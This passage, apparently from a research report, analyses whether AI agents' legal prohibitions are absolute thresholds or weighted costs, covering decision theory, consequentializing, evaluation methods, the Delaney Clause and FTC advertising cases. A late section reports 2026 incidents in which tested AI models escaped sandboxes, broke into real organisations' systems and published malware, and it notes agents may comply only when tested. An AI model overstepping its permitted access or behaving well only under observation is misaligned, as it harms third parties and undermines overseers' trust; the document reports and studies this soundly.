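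According to a passage Lawfare quotes from the 2025 article, an agent must be able to tell whether an action runs an "undue risk" of violating the law. "Undue" could set a fixed threshold, so that a 6% risk is too high whatever the benefit, or it could require the agent to weigh risk against benefit, so that the same risk is too high for a small contract but acceptable for a large one. The Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness uses "unjustifiable" in the second sense, so a developer who borrowed that word would bring benefits back into the decision.

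### What "never" leaves open

AI companies have published some rules in absolute terms. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) lists "red-line principles" that apply wherever the company deploys its models. One is that the models must never help anyone cause very serious harm, including violence. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, which announced a document describing how the company wants its model Claude to behave, uses the term "hard constraints" for rules about a few especially high-stakes behaviours that Claude should never engage in.

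The word "never" means that no benefit can justify a violation, but it doesn't specify how sure a model must be that a request would lead to one before it refuses. For example, if someone asks how a common industrial chemical reacts with water, there is a very small chance that the answer will help a person hurt others. As with other absolute prohibitions, a usable threshold has to lie somewhere between any chance at all and complete certainty.

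Anthropic argues for using bright-line rules sparingly. They can make a model's behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable, but a model may apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated, or follow them too rigidly. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to understand the reasons for its instructions and to rely on judgment across a wide range of situations. When a request is doubtful, the model has to decide whether a hard constraint applies or the matter is left to its judgment. If it considers how much good it could do when deciding this, a large enough benefit might lead it to conclude that the constraint doesn't apply. A developer can avoid this by telling the model to consider only the evidence that the request is of the forbidden kind.

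OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that the document's preamble should help resolve ambiguity in how to apply the rest. Interpreting a rule by its purpose is a familiar legal method and often a good one. An absolute rule can remain absolute under this method if the aim of preventing serious harm settles whether a request is forbidden. But if usefulness also counts, the probability needed to trigger the rule might rise with the value of the answer, and the rule would again resemble a weighted consideration.

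### Testing for a fixed limit

A developer's description may not match what an agent learned in training, so an evaluator would want to test the agent itself. The evaluator has to vary the probability of illegality and the size of the benefit separately. Offering a larger reward for an obviously illegal act is not enough, because an agent with a fixed limit of 5% and an agent with the procedure in O'Keefe's blog post would both refuse, although they treat a 60% risk of illegality very differently.

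Two decisions can be enough to rule out a weighing rule. Suppose an agent accepts a 2% risk of breaking the law for a task worth 1 million euros, but refuses an 8% risk for a task worth 1 billion. If it follows a weighing rule, the first decision means that the weight it gives to breaking the law is at most 1 million / 0.02, or 50 million euros. The second means that the weight is more than 1 billion / 0.08, or 12.5 billion euros. No single weight fits both decisions, but an agent that refuses any risk above 5% would make both.

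The evaluator would need to repeat each test many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same situation. The agent might also value each additional euro less than the last, as in the ceiling model. To reduce that problem, the evaluator could use a smaller difference in benefits, such as 1 million and 10 million euros. Refusing an 8% risk for 10 million implies a weight above 125 million, which is still inconsistent with accepting the first task.

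The evaluator should also hold the chance of detection constant. If an agent becomes more cautious only when it is likely to be caught, it is responding to punishment rather than illegality. O'Keefe's blog post describes a law-following agent as one that tries to obey the law even when it is unlikely to face consequences. One could test this by telling the agent that nobody will review a transfer and seeing whether it still refuses to make it at an 8% risk.

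Tests of this kind can show that an agent does not give a prohibition a particular weight, but they cannot rule out that some other benefit would change its decision. An agent that refuses an 8% risk for a billion euros might still accept it for a trillion, or to save a thousand lives.

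## Whether the same verdicts make it the same rule

If two rules give the same verdict in every case, no test of an agent's choices can tell them apart. In the earlier example of the company's AI agent, a threshold that rises with the benefit can match a weighing rule with a weight of 50 million euros. A fixed threshold of 5% can also match it, provided that the agent weighs risks below 5% at the same rate and no benefit can reach 2.5 million euros. A critic will say that in both cases the prohibition is only a weight. Whether the critic is right depends on whether a moral rule is more than a list of the acts it permits and forbids.

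### Rewriting a prohibition as a ranking

Philosophers have argued about this mainly in connection with consequentializing, which means rewriting a moral theory so that it ranks outcomes and permits an act only if no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. In a 1993 passage quoted in Baumann's *Going Algorithmic*, James Dreier proposed doing this by counting whatever features of an act are relevant under the original theory among the act's consequences. If the original theory forbids breaking promises, the new version counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that philosophers can rewrite any plausible theory this way.

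Nozick's example of the mob shows what the recipe requires for a prohibition on punishing the innocent. The outcome has to include the punishment itself as well as its effects. Dreier points out that my having told a lie is a consequence of my lying, even though the lie didn't cause it. But the mob will violate more rights than the authorities would by punishing one man, so a ranking that counts everyone's violations equally still favours punishing him to stop the mob. So the ranking has to differ from person to person. The authorities must rank the outcome in which they punish him below the one in which the mob riots, though a bystander may rank the two in the opposite order. And if the authorities must not punish one innocent person today even to stop themselves from punishing two next week, the ranking has to depend on the time as well.

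This can look like a trick, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* cites Nozick as an early critic of such gimmicks. Some consequentializers reply that they have an independent reason for the personal rankings, since people bear a special responsibility for their own actions.

Campbell Brown argues that the recipe fails for some theories. A theory might forbid every act open to someone, as a 5% filter does for the driver whose brakes have failed. An ordinary ranking always has at least one outcome that nothing outranks, so the rewritten theory must permit at least one act. Dreier replies that a theory that forbids every option is implausible anyway. Others suggest ranking three or more outcomes in a circle, so that each ranks below another, but Brown denies that a consequentialist can accept such a ranking.

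### From certain cases to risky ones

Some philosophers consequentialize because decision theory needs numbers for outcomes, and a theory rewritten as a ranking can supply them. Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) argue in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories, though some variations fit less easily. They add that even if a model gives the right answers about what to do, it may misrepresent the motivation behind the theory.

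A ranking also contains less information than decision theory needs. Suppose a judge would not punish a man known to be innocent for any available benefit, and no benefit exceeds 1,000 units. Any weight above 1,000 against punishing the innocent gives the same verdict. But if there is only a 1% chance that the man is innocent, a weight of 2,000 counts for 20 units against punishing him, and a weight of 1 million counts for 10,000. Two judges who agree whenever guilt or innocence is certain might therefore disagree about nearly every real trial. Baumann suggests an infinite negative value for breaking an absolute ban, but that would make every risk equally bad, as in the case of the doctor with the three drugs.

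In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar argues that deontologists can calculate expected values without becoming consequentialists. The numbers can measure how strongly an agent's reasons support an act if the world is a certain way, rather than how good the outcome is, and these reasons can include duties that apply only to that agent. Lazar keeps decision theory's claims that we can rank reasons by strength and that we should weight them by their probability. He rejects the usual argument for maximising expected value, that it produces better results in the long run, because a deontologist doesn't think good results justify every means.

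Lazar also rejects the rule that one must always choose the option with the highest expected value, and supports this with three cases about runaway trolleys.

- You may divert a trolley away from ten people, although it will then kill two others.
- If two trolleys are running and you can stop only one, you may save your son instead of ten strangers.
- You may not save your son by diverting a trolley towards two people.

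Suppose you may kill two people to save ten, and may save your son instead of the ten, but may not kill two people to save your son. On a single scale, these verdicts are inconsistent unless the options happen to be finely balanced. If saving ten people outweighs killing two, and saving your son outweighs saving ten, then saving your son should outweigh killing two. Lazar avoids this by measuring reasons on two scales, one for how well they justify an act and another for how strongly they require it. Saving ten people can justify killing two but can't require you to let your son die, while the duty not to kill two people can require that. A deontologist who accepts all three verdicts therefore disagrees with any single-scale rule, even when everyone knows the facts.

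Even where the verdicts agree, the agent could have reached them by different calculations. Suppose killing someone for certain has a disvalue of 1,000, and a theory gives a 10% risk of killing a disvalue of 50 instead of 100. We could get 50 by treating the 10% probability as if it were 5%, or by keeping the probability and counting a killing at that level of risk as 500. Lazar prefers to adjust the value because taking a greater risk with someone's life shows more disrespect, which is a moral reason rather than a fact about the evidence. An absolutist could go further and let the disvalue exceed any possible benefit once the risk reaches 5%. Calculating expected values therefore doesn't commit anyone to a single finite weight.

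### Two names for one rule

Dreier thinks that a theory and its consequentialized counterpart are the same theory in different notation, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. According to Baumann, Dreier's main reason is that our idea of a good outcome has too little content to be separated from our idea of what to choose. If calling an outcome bad means only that the agent should avoid it, then saying that an act is forbidden because its outcome ranks lower adds nothing to saying that it is forbidden. The features of a situation that affect the verdict are what matter, and the two theories agree about those.

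Even if Dreier is right, it doesn't follow that a prohibition is only a weight, because the translation works in both directions. One could turn any consequentialist theory into a long list of acts to do and avoid. Portmore sketches a more elegant version, on which we treat people as ends in themselves just when we give equal consideration to everyone's interests in maximising total utility. This theory has a Kantian principle and utilitarian verdicts. If shared verdicts showed that a prohibition is really a weight, they would also show that a weight is really a prohibition. Brown compares consequentializing to hiring someone to paint your red house blue, only for the painter to leave it red and build a blue replica next door.

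But the critic can show that some thresholds are not absolute without relying on Dreier's view, because whether a prohibition is absolute depends only on its verdicts. For a benefit of 50 million euros, the company's rising threshold permits even a violation that is certain to occur, so it isn't absolute, whatever reasons the company gives for it. The fixed threshold, by contrast, forbids a 5% risk in every possible case if no benefit can ever reach 2.5 million, and so does the weighing rule that matches it. A rule can therefore be absolute even if the agent reaches its verdicts by weighing.

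### What explains the verdict

Most philosophers want a moral theory to explain why acts are wrong as well as to identify the wrong ones. Portmore, who thinks consequentializing succeeds, insists on this. Two theories can agree about every act and still disagree about what makes those acts right. Similarly, a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but having equal sides is not the same as having equal angles. Baumann adds that explanations have a direction. An absolutist might say that we should prefer not to punish an innocent man because punishing him is wrong, while a consequentialist would say that punishing him is wrong because we should prefer the outcome in which we don't punish him.

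Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, considers it more important to ask whether we should consequentialize a theory than whether we can. One of his examples, which Baumann quotes, is Frances Kamm's view that constraints are based on people's inviolability, a status that makes it impermissible to violate them. Nothing anyone does, including violating a person, can change whether that person has this status. A consequentialized version of Kamm's view would count each violation as a bad outcome, which is not the same as valuing people's inviolability.

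Christopher Howard makes a related objection using a case in which gangsters will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The natural explanation of why you must refuse is that the sixth person is not a mere means to saving the others. Howard argues that a consequentializer must instead appeal to your preference for keeping your own hands clean, which seems self-indulgent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a consequentializer can reply that the victim's value explains why you should have this preference, and the preference then explains why killing is wrong. This reply seems fair, but it makes the ranking depend on what you owe the victim, which is also the basis of the absolutist's prohibition.

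### Reasons that exclude other reasons

Joseph Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) describes another way rules with the same verdicts can differ. Ordinary reasons count for or against an act, and the stronger ones outweigh the weaker. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of Raz's examples, Ann is exhausted when a friend offers her an investment that she must accept or decline by midnight. She declines because she doesn't trust her judgement when she is this tired. Her tiredness is a reason not to decide on the merits at all. It doesn't make the investment any worse, so it doesn't count against the expected profit.

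A fixed threshold can work the same way. Once the risk of illegality reaches 5%, the agent has a reason not to act for the sake of the benefit. The benefit is still real, and the company may regret losing it, but its size no longer matters to the decision. Raz also allowed exclusionary reasons to have limited scope, so a legal prohibition could exclude a company's profits from consideration without excluding a threat to someone's life.

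A threshold that rises with the benefit cannot work like this, because the agent has to know the size of the benefit to find the threshold. Raz's distinction therefore helps only the fixed-threshold rule. An agent following that rule might reach its verdicts without considering the benefit, even if a weighing agent would reach the same ones. An agent with the rising threshold considers the benefit every time, so it seems to differ from a weighing agent only in the order of its arithmetic.

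### What a victim is owed

Lazar says deontologists typically believe that a permissible act can still wrong someone, and that the wrong then calls for a response such as an apology or reparation. Suppose an agent accepts a 4% risk of illegality for a task worth 3 million euros, and the transfer turns out to be illegal. The agent counted that risk as a loss of 2 million euros in its calculation, but no money went to the customers. The company now owes them something if the prohibition protects their rights, whereas it has no further reason to apologise if the weight of 50 million merely represents the expected cost of fines and lawsuits.

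A consequentializer could account for the apology by ranking outcomes in which the company makes amends above those in which it doesn't. The two theories would then agree about apologies too, and would differ only about why the company owes one. But a theory that matches only a prohibition's verdicts about risky acts leaves out part of the prohibition.

### Varying the chance that a choice takes effect

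Economists have looked for evidence that people care about the decision itself and not just its results. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values*, devised a test in which people decide how much to donate to a charity. The decision takes effect only with probability π. Otherwise, the charity receives an amount fixed in advance and nobody learns what the person decided.

Someone who cares only about outcomes should make the same decision whatever π is. If u(d) is the value of the outcome when a donation of d takes effect, and c is the value of the fixed outcome, the expected value of choosing d is π × u(d) + (1 − π) × c. Only the first term depends on d, so the same donation is best for every π above zero. Chen and Schonger prove this without assuming that people maximise expected value. They assume instead that people never choose a stochastically dominated option.

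Duty changes the calculation because a person can fulfil a duty by making the right decision, even if that decision never takes effect. Suppose donating 5 francs makes the outcome 4 units worse from the donor's point of view, but deciding to donate fulfils a duty worth 2 units.

| Chooser | π = 15/16 | π = 3/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about outcomes | Expects to lose 3.75, keeps the money | Expects to lose 0.75, keeps the money |
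| Puts duty first, outcomes second | Donates | Donates |
| Weighs duty against outcomes | 2 − 3.75 = −1.75, keeps the money | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, donates |

Only the person who weighs duty against outcomes changes their decision. In more complicated cases, that person might donate less as π falls or not change at all, but any change is inconsistent with caring only about outcomes.

In a laboratory in Zurich, Chen and Schonger gave most participants 20 Swiss francs and asked how much they would donate to Doctors Without Borders. Participants sealed their written decisions in envelopes. A spin of a wheel then determined whether the experimenters opened an envelope or shredded it unread, and participants knew in advance whether the chance of opening was 3/16 or 15/16. The 71 participants, out of 264, whose envelopes were opened had donated an average of 38% of the money when the chance was low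 and 25% when it was high. The evidence is modest because so few envelopes were opened, and the difference was significant only at the 10% level in a regression, although a comparison of medians reached the usual 5% level.

An online experiment with 902 people used smaller sums and more probabilities. Each person could share a 50-cent bonus with the Red Cross, and the chance that the decision would take effect ranged from 1% to 100%. On average, people gave 18% of the bonus when the decision was certain to take effect and 27% when the chance was 1%. The effect was significant at the 5% level, but the probability explained less than 1% of the variation between people. The experimenters could see every decision, so some people may have wanted to look generous.

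Chen and Schonger checked some other explanations. Participants might have wanted the charity to receive a certain amount on average. If so, a lower π should have made them donate less when the charity would otherwise get all the money, but average donations in the laboratory rose from 20% to 34%. Participants also didn't seem to think less carefully about decisions that were unlikely to matter, since they spent about as long on them as on other decisions.

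Self-image is harder to rule out. Someone might decide to donate to feel generous, and would feel that way even if the envelope were shredded. Chen and Schonger distinguish this motive from duty, but the experiment doesn't separate them. A person who treats a 1% chance as zero could also change their decision without any sense of duty, because any donation would then seem free. That explanation is less plausible in the laboratory, where the lower chance was almost 19%.

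The test reveals even less about absolute prohibitions. It would not detect someone who always puts duty first or someone who has no sense of duty, because both behave consistently. The people it does detect gave less when giving was more likely to cost them something. They weighed their duty against its cost, as critics suspect absolutists do. Each participant also saw only one probability, so the results show differences between groups but not which individuals had mixed motives.

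The method might be more useful for an AI agent, because an evaluator can ask it the same question many times. Suppose a task is worth 4 million euros and has a 6% chance of being illegal. If an agent gives illegality a weight of 50 million euros, the risk counts for 3 million euros against the task, so the agent accepts whatever the chance that its decision will take effect. An agent with a fixed threshold of 5% refuses if its decision is certain to take effect. If the decision has only a 50% chance of taking effect, the overall risk falls to 3% and the agent accepts. This switch from refusing to accepting would reveal a threshold even in an agent that attached no value to the decision itself.

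However, if no task can be worth as much as 2.5 million, both agents refuse a 6% risk whether the chance is 50% or 100%. The test distinguishes two rules by finding a choice on which they disagree, so it cannot distinguish rules that always agree.

### Looking at how the agent decides

An evaluator could instead look at how agents reach their verdicts. One method is to withhold the value of a task and see whether the agent asks for it. If the risk is 6%, an agent that excludes benefits can refuse immediately, while a weighing agent normally needs to know what the task is worth. But a weighing agent that knows no task can reach 2.5 million could also refuse immediately, so the method works only if the agent doesn't know the limit.

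*Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* describes a similar attempt using brain scans. Supporters of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba considered how willing they were to fight and die for various values, and a brain region associated with deliberate control was less active when the values were sacred to them. The lower activity could reflect following a rule instead of calculating costs and benefits, but it could also reflect a calculation that took little thought because one side was overwhelmingly heavier.

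### All possible cases and the cases so far

Consequentializers claim that two theories agree in every possible case, but evaluators can observe only a limited number of decisions. Baumann notes that agreement about all past acts is not enough to show agreement in every possible case. The company's weighing agent and its fixed-threshold agent follow different rules, even though their records may be identical only because no customer has yet offered enough to change the weighing agent's decision.

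The reason for a verdict has practical consequences here. Suppose the weight of 50 million represents the penalty for breaking the law, and parliament reduces the penalty to 5 million without making the transfer legal. The expected penalty at a 6% risk falls from 3 million euros to 300,000, so the weighing agent now accepts a task worth 1 million that it used to refuse. An agent that disregards benefits because the act may be illegal still refuses. One could have predicted this difference from the reasons for the agents' past decisions, but not from the decisions alone.

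## What can truthfully be advertised about an AI agent's legal constraints

A company that sells an agent with a 5% threshold will want to tell customers about it, and "our agent won't break the law" is easier to sell than a paragraph about probabilities. But that sentence could mean any of four things:

- The agent never acts illegally.
- The agent never knowingly acts illegally.
- Once an act is likely enough to be illegal, no benefit will make the agent do it.
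- The agent gives illegality a very heavy weight.

The table shows which rules make each claim true, assuming that the agent follows its rule correctly and that benefits have no upper limit.

| Rule | Never illegal | Never knowingly illegal | No benefit moves it | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | True if its estimates are right | True | True | True |
| Fixed threshold of 5%, ignoring smaller risks | False | True | True from 5% | False below 5% |
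| Fixed threshold of 5%, weighing smaller risks | False | True | True from 5% | True |
| Weighing rule with a weight of 50 million euros | False | False | False | True |

An agent with a fixed threshold will sometimes break the law even if it works perfectly. Suppose it makes 1,000 transfers of customer records in a year and correctly estimates that each has a 2% chance of being illegal. Every transfer is within the threshold, but on average 20 of them will be illegal.

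A promise that an agent never knowingly breaks the law is much easier to keep than a promise that it never breaks the law, but customers learn very little from it. If "knowingly" means being practically certain, as it roughly does in criminal law, an agent can keep the promise while refusing only actions that are at least 95% likely to be illegal. Such an agent might take an action that is 60% likely to be illegal, which would surprise most customers.

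The weighing agent can pass the third test if the seller caps the value of its tasks. If software blocks every task worth 2.5 million euros or more, the seller can say that no task the agent can accept will lead it to take a risk of 5% or higher. The cap is also easier to verify than the agent's motives.

Sellers also need to be careful with the word "illegally". O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that the law currently imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. They propose making agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties but not necessarily rights. Until that happens, a seller could truthfully say that any AI agent never violates its legal duties, because it doesn't have any. Customers presumably want to know whether the agent does things that would be illegal if an employee did them.

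Advocates of law-following AI can cause the same confusion. Lawfare's workshop proceedings state that such systems "by definition refuse to violate applicable laws", though the participants had doubts about perfect obedience. That wording is acceptable for defining a research goal, but a seller who called a product "law-following" would be applying the definition to an agent that might meet only the claim about benefits.

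### The Delaney Clause

American food law provides a precedent for how a regulator treats an absolute rule when the risk is very small. The Delaney Clause in the Color Additive Amendments of 1960 prohibits the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any colour additive "found" to "induce cancer in man or animal". In August 1986 the FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics applied to the skin, even though it had concluded that both caused cancer in laboratory animals.

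A panel of government scientists had estimated a user's lifetime risk of cancer to be at most one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and said that any lifetime risk below one in a million would generally qualify for an exemption. It relied on the legal doctrine of *de minimis*, under which the law does not apply to trifles.

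The consumer group Public Citizen challenged the approvals, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the FDA. In *Public Citizen, et al., Petitioners, v. Dr. Frank Young* (Williams, 1987), the court accepted the estimates and agreed that the risks were trivial. It compared a one-in-a-million risk to that of spending 1,000 minutes a year in Denver instead of Washington, because Denver's altitude exposes people to more cosmic radiation. The court still concluded, "with some reluctance", that the clause had no exception for trivial risks. Congress had told the FDA to consider a range of factors for other hazards, but it had written the cancer rule in the form "if A, then B", and a House committee had rejected proposals to soften it.

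Williams also saw that the ban could make people less safe. A manufacturer that cannot use a dye with a one in 20 million risk of cancer might switch to one that doesn't cause cancer but is toxic in another way, with a risk of one in 10 million. The cosmetics industry asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. The Justice Department's brief, *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association, Petitioner v. Public Citizen, et al*, opposed the request, and the Court declined to hear the case.

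Both sides of the argument about advertising can use this history. The Delaney Clause was workable because its ban became absolute only once a substance was found to cause cancer. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary at the time, told Congress that scientists would have full discretion to decide whether a substance had caused cancer in test animals, but none after that. Suspicion alone did not trigger the ban, but after a finding, neither the usefulness of the dye nor the smallness of the risk mattered. This is much like a fixed threshold, and people have always described the clause as an absolute ban, so a seller could reasonably ask to describe an AI agent's fixed threshold the same way.

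But the FDA's proposed exemption was itself a fixed cut-off that did not depend on how useful a dye was, and the court refused to read an exception for one chance in 19 billion into an unqualified "shall not." A customer therefore has no reason to assume that "never" contains an exception for one chance in 25.

When Congress changed the rule for pesticide residues, it changed the wording to match. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 removed these residues from the Delaney Clause for food additives and instead required a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from exposure. The Act also lets regulators give benefits limited weight. For certain residues, they may accept up to twice the usual lifetime risk if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater danger or prevents a significant disruption of the food supply. In the terms used earlier, this threshold rises with the stakes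 and then levels off.

The Delaney Clause still applies to colours. In January 2025 the FDA relied on it to withdraw approval for Red No. 3 in food, although the agency said the way the dye causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans.

### Advertising law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices in the United States. A claim is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead customers acting reasonably under the circumstances" and is material, which roughly means that it could affect a customer's decision. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, quotes this test in a comment to the FTC and adds that the agency need not show that the claim deceived anyone. Advertisers must also have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, and later tests showing that the claim was true are no defence.

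The closest case to advertising an AI agent as "lawful by design" concerns the software company accessiBe. It claimed that its plug-in, accessWidget, could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a technical standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. In January 2025 the FTC alleged that the plug-in had not done this for all of its users' sites. That April the FTC approved a final order that required accessiBe to pay $1 million and barred it from claiming that its automated products can make or keep any website compliant unless it has the evidence. The problem was that accessiBe's claim covered every website, and a claim that an agent never breaks the law would be universal in the same way.

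The FTC's January 2025 order *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* concerns a company that advertised a "robot lawyer". DoNotPay paid $193,000 without admitting or denying the allegations. The order bars it from claiming that its service applies the relevant laws to a subscriber's situation unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as tests, research or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated the evidence objectively, using methods the profession accepts as accurate.

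A law-following agent has to apply the law to particular situations. If a seller advertises that its agent refuses any act with at least a 5% chance of being illegal, a reasonable customer will assume that the agent can tell a 2% chance from a 20% chance. The seller therefore needs evidence that the agent's estimates are accurate, as well as evidence that it refuses acts above the threshold. DoNotPay must also keep any test results that contradict or cast doubt on its claims, and it would be good for sellers of agents to do the same without being ordered to.

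Neither order sets a precedent as a court's judgment does, since each binds only the company and the people acting with it. The FTC has also become more selective. In December 2025, it set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could produce fake product reviews (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). The agency now considered it wrong to condemn a tool merely because people might misuse it. But according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, the FTC said in the same announcement that it would continue to pursue those who deceive consumers about what their AI can do. It has since done so, announcing in August 2026 that it had finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026).

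The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) is mainly about companies that steer a system's answers towards undisclosed ideological ends, but it also bears on agents that put the law ahead of their customers. It warns that steering a system contrary to consumers' reasonable expectations may be deceptive even when the company does it to comply with a state law. A company may be able to avoid this problem by being truthful about its model's aims. According to the law firm Reed Smith, this would take repeated, clear and conspicuous disclosure that the system puts certain objectives ahead of what users request. On that reasoning, a sentence deep in the terms of service would not be enough, and a seller should say plainly that its agent will sometimes refuse a customer's orders on legal grounds.

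Disclosure does not replace evidence, though. When a member of the public asked for DoNotPay's order to require disclaimers about possible inaccuracies, the FTC declined, answering that the company would need evidence before making any claims about legal services.

European law reaches similar results through different rules. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders to mislead consumers, and even a factually correct statement can break the rule if its overall presentation is likely to deceive. Courts and regulators can require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is inadequate. The UK has comparable rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, under which the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. These laws protect consumers. Many buyers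 of AI agents will be businesses, which the EU and the UK protect through separate rules against misleading advertising.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower. It prohibits developers of the most computationally demanding AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or about how they manage those risks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law might therefore cover a claim that an agent could never carry out a cyberattack, but it would not cover an exaggerated claim about customer records.

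### Three million clean trials

Suppose a seller wants to advertise that its agent breaks the law in fewer than one in a million tasks. If the true rate is r, the probability of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The seller can reject any rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 for r gives about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. After n clean trials, the seller can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. One violation in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

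| Advertised rate | Trials needed with no violations | Trials needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Even three million trials without a violation would not justify advertising that an agent "never" breaks the law. The true violation rate could still be just under one in a million, and at that rate an agent that customers use for 10 million tasks a year would break the law about ten times a year.

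The trials also have to be independent, which is harder than running a lot of them. Suppose the seller writes 3,000 scenarios and runs each 1,000 times. If the agent tends to make the same mistake each time a scenario is repeated, the repeats add almost no evidence. The seller has effectively tested 3,000 cases, and the bound is one in 1,000.

Someone must also decide whether each act in the tests was legal. Lawfare's proceedings note that the law varies by jurisdiction and even briefs from the largest law firms frequently contain errors. They also list features to check in any benchmark, including whether the test cases resemble real use and whether they might leak into future models' training data. A seller who tested an agent on German data-protection law has little evidence about how it would handle American tax law.

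Finally, the agent might behave differently when nobody is testing it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls this "performative compliance" and argues that no robust method yet exists for guaranteeing in advance that an agent will obey the law. If an agent can recognise a test, three million clean trials show only how it behaves in tests. The paper therefore recommends monitoring agents after release, which would also give the seller evidence from real tasks.

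O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want the US government to be required to use a specified evaluation method to prove that its AI agents follow the law before deploying them. The method would have to deal with all of these difficulties. It would also need to specify an acceptable rate of violations, since sampling can't prove that the rate is zero.

Trials can support claims about how often something happens, but they cannot cover every possible benefit of a task. If the threshold is in ordinary software outside the model, the seller can offer better evidence, because an auditor can read the code and confirm that it compares the estimated probability with 5% and never receives the task's value. The auditor would still have to check where the estimate comes from.

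### Agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026 two developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) reported that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the solutions to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks in order to measure what they could do.

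The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were instructed to break into fictional companies and told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left them connected. Further disclosures followed within days. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent had faked identities to plant malware and another had broken into a real website.

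There were six such intrusions in Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If all the runs had been independent and free of intrusions, they would have put the rate below about one in 47,000. Neither figure would belong in an advertisement, because four of the six intrusions came from the same test and so were not independent. In many of the other runs, the model may never have come near a real system, so the rate among runs that offered a real target could be far higher.

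The three Claude models behaved differently, which shows how much the wording of a claim matters. An experimental research model concluded late in its run that its target was real, and stopped rather than knowingly continue. But it had already gained access, so if a person who did the same would have broken the law, it would be wrong to say that the model never did anything illegal.

A seller who advertises that an agent "never knowingly" acts illegally ought to specify which facts the agent has to know. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was inside a real company's system, and it carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It is unclear whether it knowingly acted illegally, because it knew that the target was real but may have believed that it had permission.

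Claude Mythos 5 poses the most troubling problem for fixed thresholds. Early in its run, it noted that if the internet was real, its plan to publish a malicious software package would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The package was publicly available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. A 5% threshold would not have stopped the model if it had estimated a 1% chance that the internet was real.

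The goal of completing the task may have biased the model toward this conclusion, although one run cannot establish that. If so, a fixed 5% threshold can fail because the agent lowers its estimate of the legal risk when the task is more valuable. Before advertising that no benefit moves its agent, a seller should therefore test the agent on the same doubtful transfer at different values and compare its estimates. If the agent puts the chance of illegality at 8% when the transfer is worth 1 million euros and 3% when it is worth 1 billion, the claim is false.

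The Claude models in these incidents had their usual safety training but ran without the additional monitoring and filters that protect the public versions, so the incidents don't refute any claim about a finished product. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and it warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated cases. However, a seller cannot rely on safeguards missing from the version a customer receives, so the evidence for a claim has to come from tests of the whole system as sold.

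### Whether "inviolable" misleads

Suppose the company with the 5% threshold advertises "inviolable legal constraints". The objection to "inviolable" is that customers will think it describes results. They will expect an agent that doesn't break the law, but if each transfer carries a 2% risk, the agent will break it about 20 times in 1,000 transfers. The company knows this in advance because it chose the threshold. The people whose records the agent sends abroad may care even less than the customers about how the agent decided to send them.

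A defender of absolute wording can point out that we often state rules in absolute terms even when we know that people will apply them imperfectly. A bank may say that it never lends to anyone under 18, though it sometimes lends to a 17-year-old because its checks miss a forged document. Nobody would call the bank's statement a lie, because it describes the bank's policy, which has no exceptions, rather than its lending record. The bank could make fewer mistakes by checking more carefully, but it has decided that further checks aren't worth the trouble.

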